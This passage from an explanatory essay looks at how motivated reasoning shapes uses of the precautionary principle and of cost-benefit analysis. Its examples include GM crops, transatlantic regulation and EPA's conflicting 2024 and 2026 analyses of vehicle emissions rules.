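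The ecologist in the wheat example might use this method. Her rule requires field trials for any new plant that could pass a trait to wild relatives. Suppose she realises that it would also apply to a garden flower with a slightly different petal colour. She is confident that the flower is harmless, so she limits the rule to traits that could help a wild plant spread. She has changed her principle to get the verdict she wanted on the flower. But the new rule better explains her original worry, and she still has to apply it to gene-edited wheat, where disease resistance might well help a wild grass spread.

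One reader of Schwitzgebel's article, Jeremy Pierce, objected that it made the proper method of ethics look like a fallacy. Pierce argued that if we learn which principles are right by studying our judgements about cases, then philosophers who adopt the doctrine of double effect after reading about the boxcar are doing what they should. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle reached this way might even be true, but that philosophers' support for it seemed to depend on the order in which they saw the cases, which they would not themselves accept as a reason.

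This reply is convincing where the effect is real, and it applies even better to Chip and Tyrone. But in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls set aside judgements that people make without confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. By that standard, the agronomist should not revise her principles to fit her belief that her own firm's wheat deserves approval. People who agree that race is irrelevant should also set aside a judgement that depends on the victim's race, but they do not know that theirs does, so they would treat it as a considered judgement and fit their principles to it.

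Reflective equilibrium also requires more than agreement between one principle and two cases. Liberals who saw Tyrone first and liberals who saw Chip first each reached a consistent position, but the two groups' positions differed. Someone using the method properly would have to consider many other cases and ask what could justify the principle apart from the verdicts it supports.

### When rationalisation is useful

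Cushman later defended rationalisation in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). In Cushman's sense, people rationalise when, after acting, they invent beliefs and desires that would have made the action reasonable, and then adopt them. The invented reasons are fictional, since the person did not act on them. Cushman argued that they can still be useful because people's actions often come from habits, instincts and social norms, which can contain information the person has never put into words.

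For example, an experienced plant operator might refuse to restart a pump because something about it feels wrong. When asked why, she says the pressure rose too quickly. She wasn't conscious of this reason at the time, but years of work may have taught her to react to that sign. If she now adopts the belief that a fast rise in pressure is dangerous, the rationalisation turns what she knew only as a feeling about one pump into something she can explain to a colleague, test and use in planning.

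The argument applies most directly to actions, but it extends fairly naturally to moral principles, and Cushman connected it with reflective equilibrium. A person who recoils from a new use of technology and then looks for a principle to explain the reaction may discover something they care about. This gives some support to people who oppose a technology before they can say why.

But rationalisation can only recover useful information if the original reaction contained some. The operator had seen many pumps fail, but nobody has comparable experience of a technology that has only just appeared. An immediate feeling about it must therefore come largely from other sources, such as older technologies, the companies involved or friends' views. The campaigner in the wheat example may have good reasons to distrust large seed companies, and examining his reaction might lead him to a sound principle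 about who should control the supply of seed. But his dislike of the companies is not evidence of whether the wheat will cross with wild grasses, and "better safe than sorry" poorly describes what bothers him.

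## How the precautionary principle can support opposite conclusions

The campaigner in the wheat example settled on "better safe than sorry" without having to distort it. The agronomist could have used the same words to argue for approval, because each year without the new wheat is another year of spraying fungicide, and nobody can prove that the spraying is harmless. The many versions of the precautionary principle share a structure but let the person applying them decide much of the content.

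### Three blanks

The philosopher Neil Manson described this structure in 2002, and Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, built on his description. Every version has a damage condition, which sets what kind of harm counts and how bad it must be. A knowledge condition sets how much evidence must connect an activity with the harm. Finally, there is a remedy. Put together, they make a sentence with three blanks:

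*If there is evidence at least as strong as E that an activity may cause harm at least as bad as H, take action R.*

The remedy is one part of the precautionary principle that is open to interpretation. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting its extent and preparing to repair it afterwards. Two people who both want "precaution" about a new crop could therefore be asking for different things, one for a ban and the other for a clean-up fund.

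Genetically modified crops show how much the precautionary principle's conclusions depend on the details it leaves open. Bt maize carries a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain insect pests, and around 2000 some people feared that it also harmed monarch butterflies. Golden rice contains added genes that let it supply vitamin A, which many children in poor countries lack.

| | Reading that supports a ban | Reading that forbids a ban |
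|---|---|---|
| Activity in question | Planting the crops | Banning the crops |
| Harm | Lasting damage to wild plants and insects | Hunger, malnutrition and heavier pesticide use |
| Evidence | Scientists cannot rule the harm out | Scientists cannot rule the harm out |
| Action | Ban the crops | Do not ban the crops |

People can use the precautionary principle to argue for or against the same technology. Bt maize might kill harmless insects, which is a reason to restrict it, but farmers who plant it may also spray less insecticide, which is a reason to allow it. Both arguments require only the same weak evidence that harm is possible, and people can make either one without saying anything false.

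The Wingspread wording cannot settle the matter, because it protects "human health or the environment" without ranking them. Turner and Hartzell considered splitting it into one principle for health and another for the environment, but someone would still have to decide which to follow when they conflict. Many opponents of modified crops deny there is a conflict, since they believe giving up the technology would be better for both people and nature in the long run. If they are right, the case against a ban fails because of facts about farming and hunger that are not part of the principle.

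Requiring stronger evidence of harm narrows the choice of risks to which the precautionary principle can be applied. If the slightest sign of harm is enough, the principle applies even to a gardener using a little weed killer. But requiring solid evidence excludes cases where scientists are uncertain, which are the cases the principle was meant for. Turner and Hartzell concluded that nobody can make the Wingspread wording precise without making it implausible.

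### Why the strong form forbids everything

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. This version requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. The risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility.

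The argument also depends on the premise that regulation creates risks of the same kind. A regulator who demands long trials of a new drug protects patients from side effects, but leaves other patients without a treatment that might have saved them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

Even the expense of a rule can cause harm. American officials proposed lowering the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, at a cost of over $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives saved each year ranged from about five to more than a hundred. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would force some water companies to close, and that people would then dig wells with even more arsenic in them. If that is plausible, the strong precautionary principle forbids the stricter limit as well as the looser one.

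The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on precautionary principles objects that Sunstein attacks a straw man, because most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers and the harms of regulating and not regulating are seldom equal. That description fits the Rio wording, which Sunstein did not oppose. He regarded weak versions as truisms that are still useful against interest groups who demand proof of harm before anyone acts.

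The strong version has also had defenders, including a 1994 European conference on the seas, which declared that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is sufficient to stop it. Limiting the principle to severe dangers does not remove the contradiction about modified crops, because hunger is a severe danger too.

### Five habits of mind

If the strong principle forbids everything, it is puzzling that so many people find it helpful. Sunstein's explanation is that they see only some of the risks, because of five habits of mind:

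- **Loss aversion.** People dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so damage from a new crop weighs more with them than harvests that nobody has yet grown.
- **Belief in a benevolent nature.** Human interventions seem more dangerous than natural things, and a modified plant more suspect than a wild one.
- **The availability heuristic.** People judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind.
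- **Probability neglect.** They think about how terrible an outcome would be and forget to ask how likely it is.
- **System neglect.** They overlook the further effects of a rule, such as what farmers will plant or spray instead.

*The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (Sunstein, 2006) describes an experiment on the availability heuristic. Participants read about a fictitious illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus, imagined having it for three weeks and wrote down what that would be like. Some read that it caused headaches and aching muscles, which are easy to imagine, while others read that it caused an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Those who read about the easily imagined symptoms thought themselves much more likely to catch the illness.

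None of these habits requires a motive. A person who has seen a photograph of dead butterflies may fear Bt maize more than hunger without wanting either fear to be justified. The habits can also favour supporters of a technology. Where farmers have grown modified maize for years, a ban would take something away from them, so loss aversion could make the ban's risks more noticeable than the crop's.

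However, other people can have a motive for encouraging these habits. Sunstein (2005), in *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, holds that politicians and interest groups exploit them to direct public attention. Sunstein's earlier article gives the example of European farmers who invoke precaution to keep out American competitors, who are much more likely to grow genetically modified crops. This would be a strategic and possibly conscious use of the principle, but there is little evidence for it in the article. The passage Sunstein quotes in support is about vandalism at British test sites and the relaxed attitude of American consumers.

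In *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* (2009), the philosopher Steve Clarke adds a reason that has less to do with psychology. He points out that people apply the precautionary principle to one proposed action at a time, so they find no contradiction unless they think to apply it to the precaution as well. Cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, includes comparing the alternatives.

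### Whether the same biases would spoil cost-benefit analysis

Sunstein's case against precaution seems to favour cost-benefit analysis, which does not paralyse anyone. Clarke (2010) objected in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle* that Sunstein cannot use bias against only one of the two methods. If people constantly overlook possible outcomes, they will also overlook them when listing costs and benefits. The same oversights keep the precautionary principle from paralysing people in practice. Sunstein would therefore have to show that biased people make worse policy with the precautionary principle than with cost-benefit analysis, and his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* does not show this.

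Clarke considered and rejected four quick ways to repair Sunstein's argument, but thought a slower one might work. It would need both conceptual argument and evidence about how far people can reduce their biases.

Clarke's objection is a good one. In the wheat example, the agronomist added up costs and benefits and still entered zero for crossing with wild grasses. A critic who reads her analysis can see the zero and ask about it, whereas someone who calls for precaution may never mention the risks of delay. This is a plausible advantage of cost-benefit analysis, but whether it leads to better decisions is the kind of question Clarke wanted evidence on.

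### Attempts to repair the principle

Defenders have tried to stop the principle from contradicting itself, for example by proposing to ignore any threat that falls below a fixed standard of evidence. Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's side effects also meet that standard.

Other defenders appeal to the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, the damage a modified crop does should count for more than the hunger it might have relieved. Steel replies that a government that bans a crop is also acting, so it would be causing the harm that results from the ban.

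In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner addresses this problem by limiting the principle to cases where extreme caution makes sense. His version uses maximin, a rule that selects the option with the best worst case. Suppose a cautious policy would be worth either 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and a bolder policy either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the cautious policy because its worst case is 6 rather than 5, even though the bolder policy could be worth 15. This is usually too timid, so Gardiner allows maximin only under four conditions. Three come from John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes. Gardiner adds a fourth, that the threats must be realistic.

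The conditions of Gardiner's principle can be met for a ban on modified crops in one country but not in another. People in a rich country with plenty of food may care very little about slightly cheaper maize. If they also had realistic grounds to fear an ecological catastrophe, the principle would support a ban. In a country where children go blind for lack of vitamin A, a ban on golden rice might not guarantee an acceptable minimum, so the principle would not support it. Someone who opposed the crops in the first country and accepted them in the second could be applying the principle consistently.

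The conditions that make the principle clear also mean that it seldom applies. Clarke (2009) argues that it covers far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution have in mind. Steel adds that the conditions make the decision so easy that several rival rules would give the same answer, so these cases reveal little about harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about the central cases. The conditions also contain words such as "unacceptable" and "realistic", on which people with different aims can disagree. Gardiner accepts this about climate change, where he thinks the real dispute is over whether the conditions hold.

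Steel's own version keeps the three blanks but restricts how people may fill them in. Scientific uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat, and the precaution must be proportional to the threat. Steel divides proportionality into two tests, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the cheaper of the consistent precautions.

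The rule "ban anything that might, for all scientists know, seriously harm health or the environment" supports a ban on modified crops. But for all scientists know, the ban might cause serious hunger, so the rule also forbids the ban and fails the consistency test. If the rule instead requires some positive evidence of serious harm, and ecologists have such evidence about a particular crop, then a ban on that crop passes unless there is also evidence that it would cause hunger. A ban that passes must still give way to a cheaper precaution that the rule also supports, such as keeping the crop away from its wild relatives.

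The consistency test stops people from relying on a merely possible harm when it suits them while ignoring equally possible harms from their own proposal. A motivated person could still get round it by describing the harm narrowly. If the only harm in the rule is the spread of engineered genes to wild plants, a ban on engineered crops passes the test however much hunger it causes, because the ban cannot spread those genes. Steel would presumably object, having criticised another defender for leaving plausible side effects out of the decision, but the test itself does not prevent such a narrow description.

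Manson raised two more problems in his review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Steel lets a concern for safety influence how scientists judge the evidence, which general approach governments adopt and which rule regulators then apply. Manson thinks Steel's approach could therefore count the possible harms of modified crops two or three times. He also objects that Steel leaves words like "catastrophic" and "irreversible" largely unexplained. Steel calls the possible effects of climate change catastrophic, but not those of a carbon tax that would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050. Most readers will probably agree with both judgements, but the two examples do not show how bad an effect must be to count as catastrophic. People rate themselves most generously on vague traits, and vague definitions of harm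 may similarly let them favour their own side.

Steel's consistency test also applies within a single decision, and Steel allows different versions of the principle for different contexts. The test would therefore not stop the campaigner from using one version for gene-edited wheat and a laxer one for varieties that breeders made by irradiating seed. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines address this by requiring precautionary measures to be consistent with similar measures that officials have already taken. They also require the measures to be based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.

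### Precaution in Europe and the United States

Europe has formally adopted the precautionary principle and the United States has not, but Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, used case studies to dispute the common assumption that Europe is therefore more cautious. The European Union was stricter about growth hormones in beef, for example, while the United States was stricter about the risk of mad cow disease in donated blood.

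Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) recognised in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* that a few well-chosen cases could support almost any view of which of the two regulates risk more strictly. They pooled hundreds of published lists of risks, merged the duplicates and removed entries that nobody could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. They then drew 100 risks at random from the 2,878 that remained. Two of the researchers independently scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004, giving +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. The two then agreed on a joint score.

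The average over all risks and years was −0.02, or 0.04 when the researchers gave less weight to scores they were unsure of. Neither figure differed significantly from zero. Individual risks followed very different courses:

| Pattern, 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
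| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or some other pattern | 12 |

Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but a change in the rules for just three to six of the 100 risks would account for this shift.

The scoring was rough. The researchers scored 33 risks as equal throughout, but they had no information about how 12 of these were regulated. They compared the rules that governments had enacted without checking whether anyone enforced them, and they gave trivial risks the same weight as grave ones. If Europe had been stricter about the most serious dangers and the United States about the rest, the average would not have shown it. The study is still much better evidence than a handful of famous disputes, and it makes it hard to believe that either side is cautious in general.

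The study is weaker evidence that anyone used the precautionary principle selectively. To show that, it would have to find officials applying the principle to one risk but not to another that is similar in the relevant ways, and it did not compare risks in this way. The American government also never accepted the principle as a general rule, so its uneven record does not show that it departed from a rule it had adopted. Sunstein adds that some unevenness is inevitable, because nobody can take strong precautions against every risk at once.

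### Motive, local knowledge or politics

Wiener and Rogers considered five explanations for the transatlantic pattern, but none fully accounted for it. The explanations were that each side had sensibly fitted its rules to the risk, that their political systems differed, that their citizens feared different things, that governments were protecting their own industries, and that their legal systems differed.

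Protecting industry is the explanation closest to a directional goal. A ban on hormone-treated beef or genetically modified maize helps European farmers who compete with American imports, and it costs Europe less if few of its farmers grow the crop. But officials may adopt a policy that benefits an industry for other reasons, and the same pattern would appear if they had honestly noticed that the precaution would cost little.

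Local knowledge could explain some of the differences too. For example, American blood banks could turn away donors who had lived in Britain during the outbreak of mad cow disease, but British blood banks could hardly do the same, because the rule would have excluded nearly everyone. The two countries could have applied the same principle to the same disease and adopted different rules.

Sunstein (2006) puts more weight on vivid events. Europe had a series of food scandals in the 1990s, most notably over mad cow disease, which killed about a hundred people. According to research by the political scientist David Vogel, this regulatory failure made Europeans more suspicious of genetically modified food. Sunstein attributes this to the availability heuristic, but calls the general explanation a hypothesis because there was too little evidence on how people in different countries perceive risks.

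The suspicion might also have been reasonable. Mad cow disease is some evidence that official assurances about food can be wrong, even though it is no evidence that modified maize is dangerous. People who took this into account would trust the next assurance less, as Reader B did in the example of the two readers. Politicians then had to answer to those voters, whatever they believed about maize. The transatlantic evidence is therefore compatible with motivated reasoning in particular disputes, but it does not favor that explanation in general.

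### Scientists on radiation and climate change

In *The Precautionary Principle in Context*, Silva and Jenkins‐Smith (2007) studied the judgements of individuals rather than the rules of governments. They surveyed scientists drawn at random from American and European subscribers to the journal *Science*. The scientists gave their views on how radiation dose affects cancer and how greenhouse gas emissions affect global temperature, and then recommended safety standards for radiation and targets for cutting emissions.

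People who were less certain about the science tended to favour more precaution about radiation, as the precautionary principle recommends. On climate change, however, those who were less certain tended to favour smaller emissions cuts, even though under the Rio Declaration's wording of the principle, uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

This apparent selective use could also arise if everyone followed the evidence as they saw it. Someone who is sure that low doses are harmless has no need for a safety margin, and someone who is sure that emissions are warming the planet has good reason to want large cuts. The consequences of a mistake may also differ, since an economy that cuts its emissions unnecessarily gives up more than a laboratory that adds some shielding.

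Motivated reasoning is another possible explanation. A scientist who dislikes economic regulation might find the climate evidence less certain for that reason, and one who dislikes nuclear power might keep finding doubts about low doses of radiation. The survey measured opinions without changing anyone's goals, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does suggest that scientific training does not lead people to apply the same rule of precaution to every subject.

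### The innovation principle

Some businesses have promoted a rival rule called the innovation principle. In 2013 the chief executives of twelve large companies, including Bayer and BASF, wrote to the heads of the European Union's institutions, asking that officials take full account of the effect on innovation whenever they consider precautionary legislation. The European Risk Forum, an industry-funded think tank in Brussels, organised the letter. The European Commission took up a version of the idea in its 2018 agenda for research and innovation.

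Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, replied that the forum's backers included chemical and tobacco companies that would profit from weaker safety rules. It said the innovation principle would give these companies a new way to challenge such rules. Critics also pointed out that the European treaties make precaution a basis of environmental policy but contain no innovation principle. Supporters answered that they wanted the innovation principle to complement precaution, not replace it.

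The innovation principle has the same three blanks as the precautionary principle, with lost innovation as the harm. A weak version only reminds officials to consider what a rule might prevent, and it is as hard to object to as the Rio wording. A strong version would forbid any rule that might hold innovation back, and it would also run into Sunstein's problem, because both having a rule and not having one can prevent innovation. A ban on an old pesticide holds back the firm that makes it, but may lead another firm to invent a safer one. Precaution can also encourage research. Arcuri argues in *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions* (2007) that a mild version of the precautionary principle stimulates learning about new technologies and does not halt them.

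Although the companies' interest in the innovation principle does not make it wrong, just as European farmers' interest in precaution does not make modified maize safe, it is a reason to look at how the companies use the principle elsewhere. A pesticide maker would be using the principle selectively if it cited innovation against a ban on its own product but supported rules that kept a rival's newer product off the market, unless it could point to a relevant difference between the products.

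## How cost-benefit analysis can support opposite conclusions

Somebody has to choose the numbers that go into a cost-benefit analysis, and accepted practice often allows a wide range. This leaves room to bend the result, even though a method that ends in a sum looks harder to bend than a verbal principle. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has recently published analyses on both sides of one question. In 2024, under Joe Biden, it tightened its limits on greenhouse gas emissions from new vehicles, and expected manufacturers to comply largely by selling more electric ones. In February 2026, under Donald Trump, it repealed the limits altogether.

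The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares EPA's two analyses. In 2024 EPA estimated that the new rules would bring net benefits of about $2.3 trillion by 2055. In 2026 it estimated that repealing them would bring net benefits in three of the four scenarios it modelled. Its forecast of the effect on emissions hardly changed. In 2024 it expected the rules to cut emissions by about 8.2 billion tonnes, and in 2026 it expected repeal to add about 8.3 billion.

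### The baseline and the effects counted

Analysts compare a policy with a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen without it. Between the two analyses, Congress ended tax credits for electric cars and blocked a Californian rule on electric lorries, so EPA had good reason to expect lower sales of electric vehicles. It also lowered its forecast of fuel prices. The research organisation Resources for the Future strongly criticises the repeal, but its paper *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) accepts these updates as standard practice.

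The forecast still left EPA with choices. These are some of the results in EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), all of which count fuel costs over a vehicle's whole life:

| Fuel prices | Discount rate | Net effect of repeal, 2027 to 2055 |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 3% | Cost of $180 billion |
| Central forecast | 7% | Saving of $89 billion |
| Low forecast | 3% | Saving of $250 billion |
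| Low forecast | 7% | Saving of $320 billion |

Changing either the fuel price or the discount rate alone turned a loss into a gain. The government's energy forecasters also publish a high-price projection, but EPA did not use it in any scenario, as FactCheck.org reported in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* (2026).

The longest-running argument is about fuel savings. Many car buyers seem willing to pay for only the first two or three years of savings. They may overlook later fuel bills, so a rule that makes cars more efficient gives them savings they would otherwise have missed. Or they may dislike something else about efficient cars, such as less power, so the rule has a cost that fuel bills don't include. In 2024 EPA relied entirely on the first explanation and counted all the savings. In 2026 it counted all of them in two scenarios and only the first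 2.5 years' worth in the other two. It thought both explanations were probably partly true and that the results marked the ends of a plausible range.

Presenting both ends is a sensible way to handle a disputed number, but the economists Kenneth Gillingham and Mark Jacobsen objected that EPA's model already included the cost of keeping cars as powerful as before, so the low-savings scenarios counted lost performance twice. Resources for the Future estimated the hidden costs to buyers directly and got $114 billion, whereas counting only 2.5 years of savings implies hidden costs of $665 billion. If the $114 billion estimate is roughly right, EPA's 2024 assumption was closer to the truth.

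EPA also changed which effects it counted. In 2024 it put a money value on climate damage and on illness and death from fine particles. In 2026 it left out both, and said its estimates of the harm from particles and ozone were too uncertain. Leaving out an uncertain harm has the same effect on the total as estimating it at zero, which is what the agronomist did with her wheat. EPA was less strict about jobs. It called employment effects too speculative to quantify, but still argued that repeal would leave companies with more money for hiring and wages.

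In the model from Resources for the Future, which covers only cars and light trucks, whether repeal produces a net gain or loss depends on whether climate damage is counted. Repeal raises manufacturers' profits by $864 billion, leaves consumers $170 billion worse off and causes $1.4 trillion of climate damage, for a net loss of about $710 billion. Without the climate damage, there would be a net gain of about $690 billion. A later article in its *Losing the Endangerment Finding* series put the harm from additional air pollution at about $780 billion, though that figure also includes harm from repealing standards for power plants.

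### The value of a life saved

To include deaths in the total, analysts usually estimate how much people pay to reduce a small risk of dying, or how much they accept to take one on. If workers accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying for $1,000 more pay, then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. US agencies have recently used values of around $10 million or somewhat more, but estimates vary widely across jobs and countries.

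If a life is valued at $10 million, the stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have to save at least 20 lives a year to justify its cost of over $200 million. At $5 million per life, it would have to save at least 40. The estimates of lives saved fell on both sides of these thresholds, so an analyst could have used credible estimates to support or oppose the limit. Analysts can also value years of life instead of lives, which makes a policy look less beneficial if it mainly protects old people.

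### The probability of a rare disaster

New technologies often have a small chance of causing a very large loss, and data do little to help estimate that chance. The law professor Daniel Farber explained why in *Uncertainty* (2012). Few large disasters are on record, so analysts cannot tell how quickly the probability falls as disasters get bigger. It falls very fast under a bell curve, but much more slowly in many systems with feedback, where one failure can set off others. The same record may be consistent with either pattern.

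Suppose that reactors of a certain design have run for a combined 300 years without a catastrophe. Even if each reactor had a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per year, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of such a record. A supporter could estimate the annual risk at one in a million and an opponent at one in two hundred, and the record would not rule out either estimate.

Some analysts leave out dangers they cannot quantify. According to Farber, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements for nuclear facilities because it could not quantify the risk. Such an omission favours the technology without anyone having to make up a low estimate of the risk.

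### The discount rate

Imagine a technology that yields $10 billion at the end of each year for 20 years, but has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $5 trillion loss in year 30. At a discount rate $r$, and with a probability $p$ of disaster, its net present value in billions of dollars is:

$$NPV = \sum_{t=1}^{20}\frac{10}{(1+r)^t} - \frac{5000\,p}{(1+r)^{30}}$$

The expected loss before discounting is $500 billion. The next table shows the benefits and the expected loss at three discount rates, along with the break-even probability, which is the chance of disaster at which the two are equal.

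| Discount rate | Present value of benefits | Present value of expected loss | Verdict | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $164 billion | $276 billion | Fails | 5.9% |
| 3% | $149 billion | $206 billion | Fails | 7.2% |
| 7% | $106 billion | $66 billion | Passes | 16.1% |

The technology is the same in every row. A higher discount rate shrinks the loss much more than the benefits because the loss comes later, and the verdict changes from rejection to approval at a rate of about 4.6 per cent. People who agree on the rate could still reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about the probability of disaster. At a rate of 3 per cent, someone who thinks the probability is 5 per cent should approve the technology, and someone who thinks it is 10 per cent should reject it. The affect heuristic could also push several of an analyst's inputs towards the same verdict.

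The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in 2003 to use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent when analysing regulations. There are serious arguments for both, since the lower rate reflects how people trade spending now against spending later and the higher one reflects what private investment earns. A 2023 revision replaced them with a single rate of 2 per cent, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023), which accompanied related guidance, starts from the average return on ten-year government bonds over 30 years, which was 1.7 per cent after inflation, and adds 0.3 points to switch to another measure of inflation.

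According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to newly proposed regulations from March 2024 and to other final ones from January 2025, and OMB restored the 2003 version in February 2025. Agencies therefore use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent again for regulations, as EPA did for the vehicle repeal. The 1992 guidance on federal programmes, which Vought reinstated two months later, has a standard rate of 7 per cent. Federal water projects have a separate rate, which is tied by formula to the yield on government bonds and can move by at most a quarter of a percentage point a year. It is 3.25 per cent for fiscal 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). In Britain, the Treasury cut its headline rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent in November 2026, as the University of York (2026) reported.

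The imaginary technology would therefore fail a cost-benefit test as a water project but pass as an ordinary federal programme. If it were assessed as a regulation, officials would have to report one failing result and one passing result, and could then publicise the one they preferred.

### Whether official analyses lean towards a chosen result

The freedom to choose inputs does not prove that analysts abuse it. In *The Clean Air Interstate Rule's Regulatory Impact Analysis*, subtitled "Advocacy Dressed up as Policy Analysis", Wagner (2009) examined EPA's analysis of a rule on power-plant pollution that drifts across state borders. Wagner concluded that such documents may serve mainly to promote an agency's decision instead of testing it. EPA was promoting a regulation, so the problem is not confined to governments that want to deregulate. However, the study covers only one rule, so it does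 not show how common such advocacy is.

American governments have repeatedly tightened or loosened vehicle emissions standards since 2000, supporting each change with a cost-benefit analysis. *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback*, a review by a group of economists in *Science*, attributes the contradictory results to selective assumptions and inconsistent readings of key evidence, not to new evidence. According to SEJ's *Trump Admin Used Bad Logic To Justify Killing Auto Emission Rules* (2026), the economists found errors in the latest analysis concerning fuel savings, the price of technology and mileage. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports that correcting these errors turns the projected gain into a net loss of $670 billion.

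The order of events also suggests that the analysis did not determine the 2026 decision. On his first day in office, the president had ordered a review of the legal basis for the limits. EPA then justified the repeal mainly by arguing that the law gave it no power to set them, a legal question that no cost-benefit analysis could answer.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecasts with what later happened for 28 regulations, most of them American. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 and too low for only three. Agencies trying to make their own rules look cheap would be expected to underestimate costs instead. However, for rules from EPA and the US workplace safety agency, the predicted cost per unit of improvement was too low about as often as too high. Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rules achieved less than expected, for instance when some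 firms did not comply, so the benefits were probably also smaller than predicted.

Forecasts for large construction projects err in the other direction. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) collected data on 258 transport projects, such as railways, bridges and roads, from 20 countries. Almost nine out of ten cost more than estimated. Across the whole sample, costs averaged 28 per cent above the estimate, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. A separate study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that forecasters had greatly overestimated how many passengers new railways would carry. Both errors make a project's benefits look larger relative to its costs.

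### Error, bias and lying

Honest forecasters can be badly wrong, but without a common cause, some of their forecasts should be too high and others too low. Biased forecasters sincerely believe their numbers, but their errors tend to go in one direction. Forecasters who lie report a different number from the one they think is most accurate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying best explained the transport figures, because honest forecasters would have learned from 70 years of overruns.

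The figures alone don't establish that conclusion. People can stay sincerely optimistic for a long time, particularly if their employers reward optimism. Governments also choose which projects to build, and Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed that this selection can produce overruns even when every forecast is honest. Suppose two tunnels would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate one at $80 million and the other at $120 million. The government builds the one with the lower estimate, and it runs 25 per cent over budget. Because the other is never built, nobody finds out that its estimate was too high.

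Direct testimony is better evidence of lying. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed forecasters who said they had repeatedly revised their figures because their superiors disliked the results. Their accounts show that some forecasters knowingly distort their figures, but not how many do. Motivated reasoning is harder to detect, because an analyst who sincerely prefers the convenient fuel price has no deception to admit.

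In publicizing the vehicle repeal, EPA officials repeatedly announced savings of over $1.3 trillion. That figure included only the avoided costs of vehicle technology and charging equipment, and left out the extra fuel and maintenance costs that EPA's own analysis weighed against them. The claim was misleading whatever the officials believed.

### Checking the assumptions

Critics could find these faults because EPA had written its assumptions down. FactCheck.org found the $180 billion loss in the agency's report. Resources for the Future could replace the assumption about fuel savings, add climate damage and calculate how much each change affected the result. Someone who says only "better safe than sorry" about the same vehicles gives critics no probability or price to dispute.

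If a supporter and an opponent of the imaginary technology both accepted a 3 per cent discount rate, they would disagree only about whether the chance of disaster is above or below about 7 per cent. They might never settle this, but they would know which evidence could change the answer. A supporter who then switched to a 7 per cent discount rate would have to do so in public.

Farber proposes a way to do something similar when nobody trusts a single probability. Officials identify the best and worst plausible cases, then decide how much weight to give the worst. Suppose experts put the chance of disaster in the example somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the technology is worth about $108 billion in the best case (2 per cent) and loses $263 billion in the worst (20 per cent). Officials should reject it if they give the worst case more than 29 per cent of the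 weight. A motivated official could still pick a convenient weight, but everyone would see that the choice was a judgement about caution and not a technical finding.

Openness helps less when the analysis is very complicated. EPA's estimates depend on large models of how manufacturers design vehicles and how customers choose them. Few members of the public could check or rerun these models, and most will hear only the headline figure. Advocates of precaution can also write down how much evidence they require and what harm they fear, as Steel's version of the principle calls for. The advantage therefore comes from explicit reasoning in general, though cost-benefit analysis requires more of it. Being able to find errors also does not answer Clarke's question about which method leads to better policy.

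### Whether outside review helps

Public comment improved the vehicle analysis somewhat. Gillingham, Jacobsen and colleagues sent EPA their criticisms of the draft in September 2025. Some no longer applied to the final version, but others still did, including the complaint that it counted lost performance twice.

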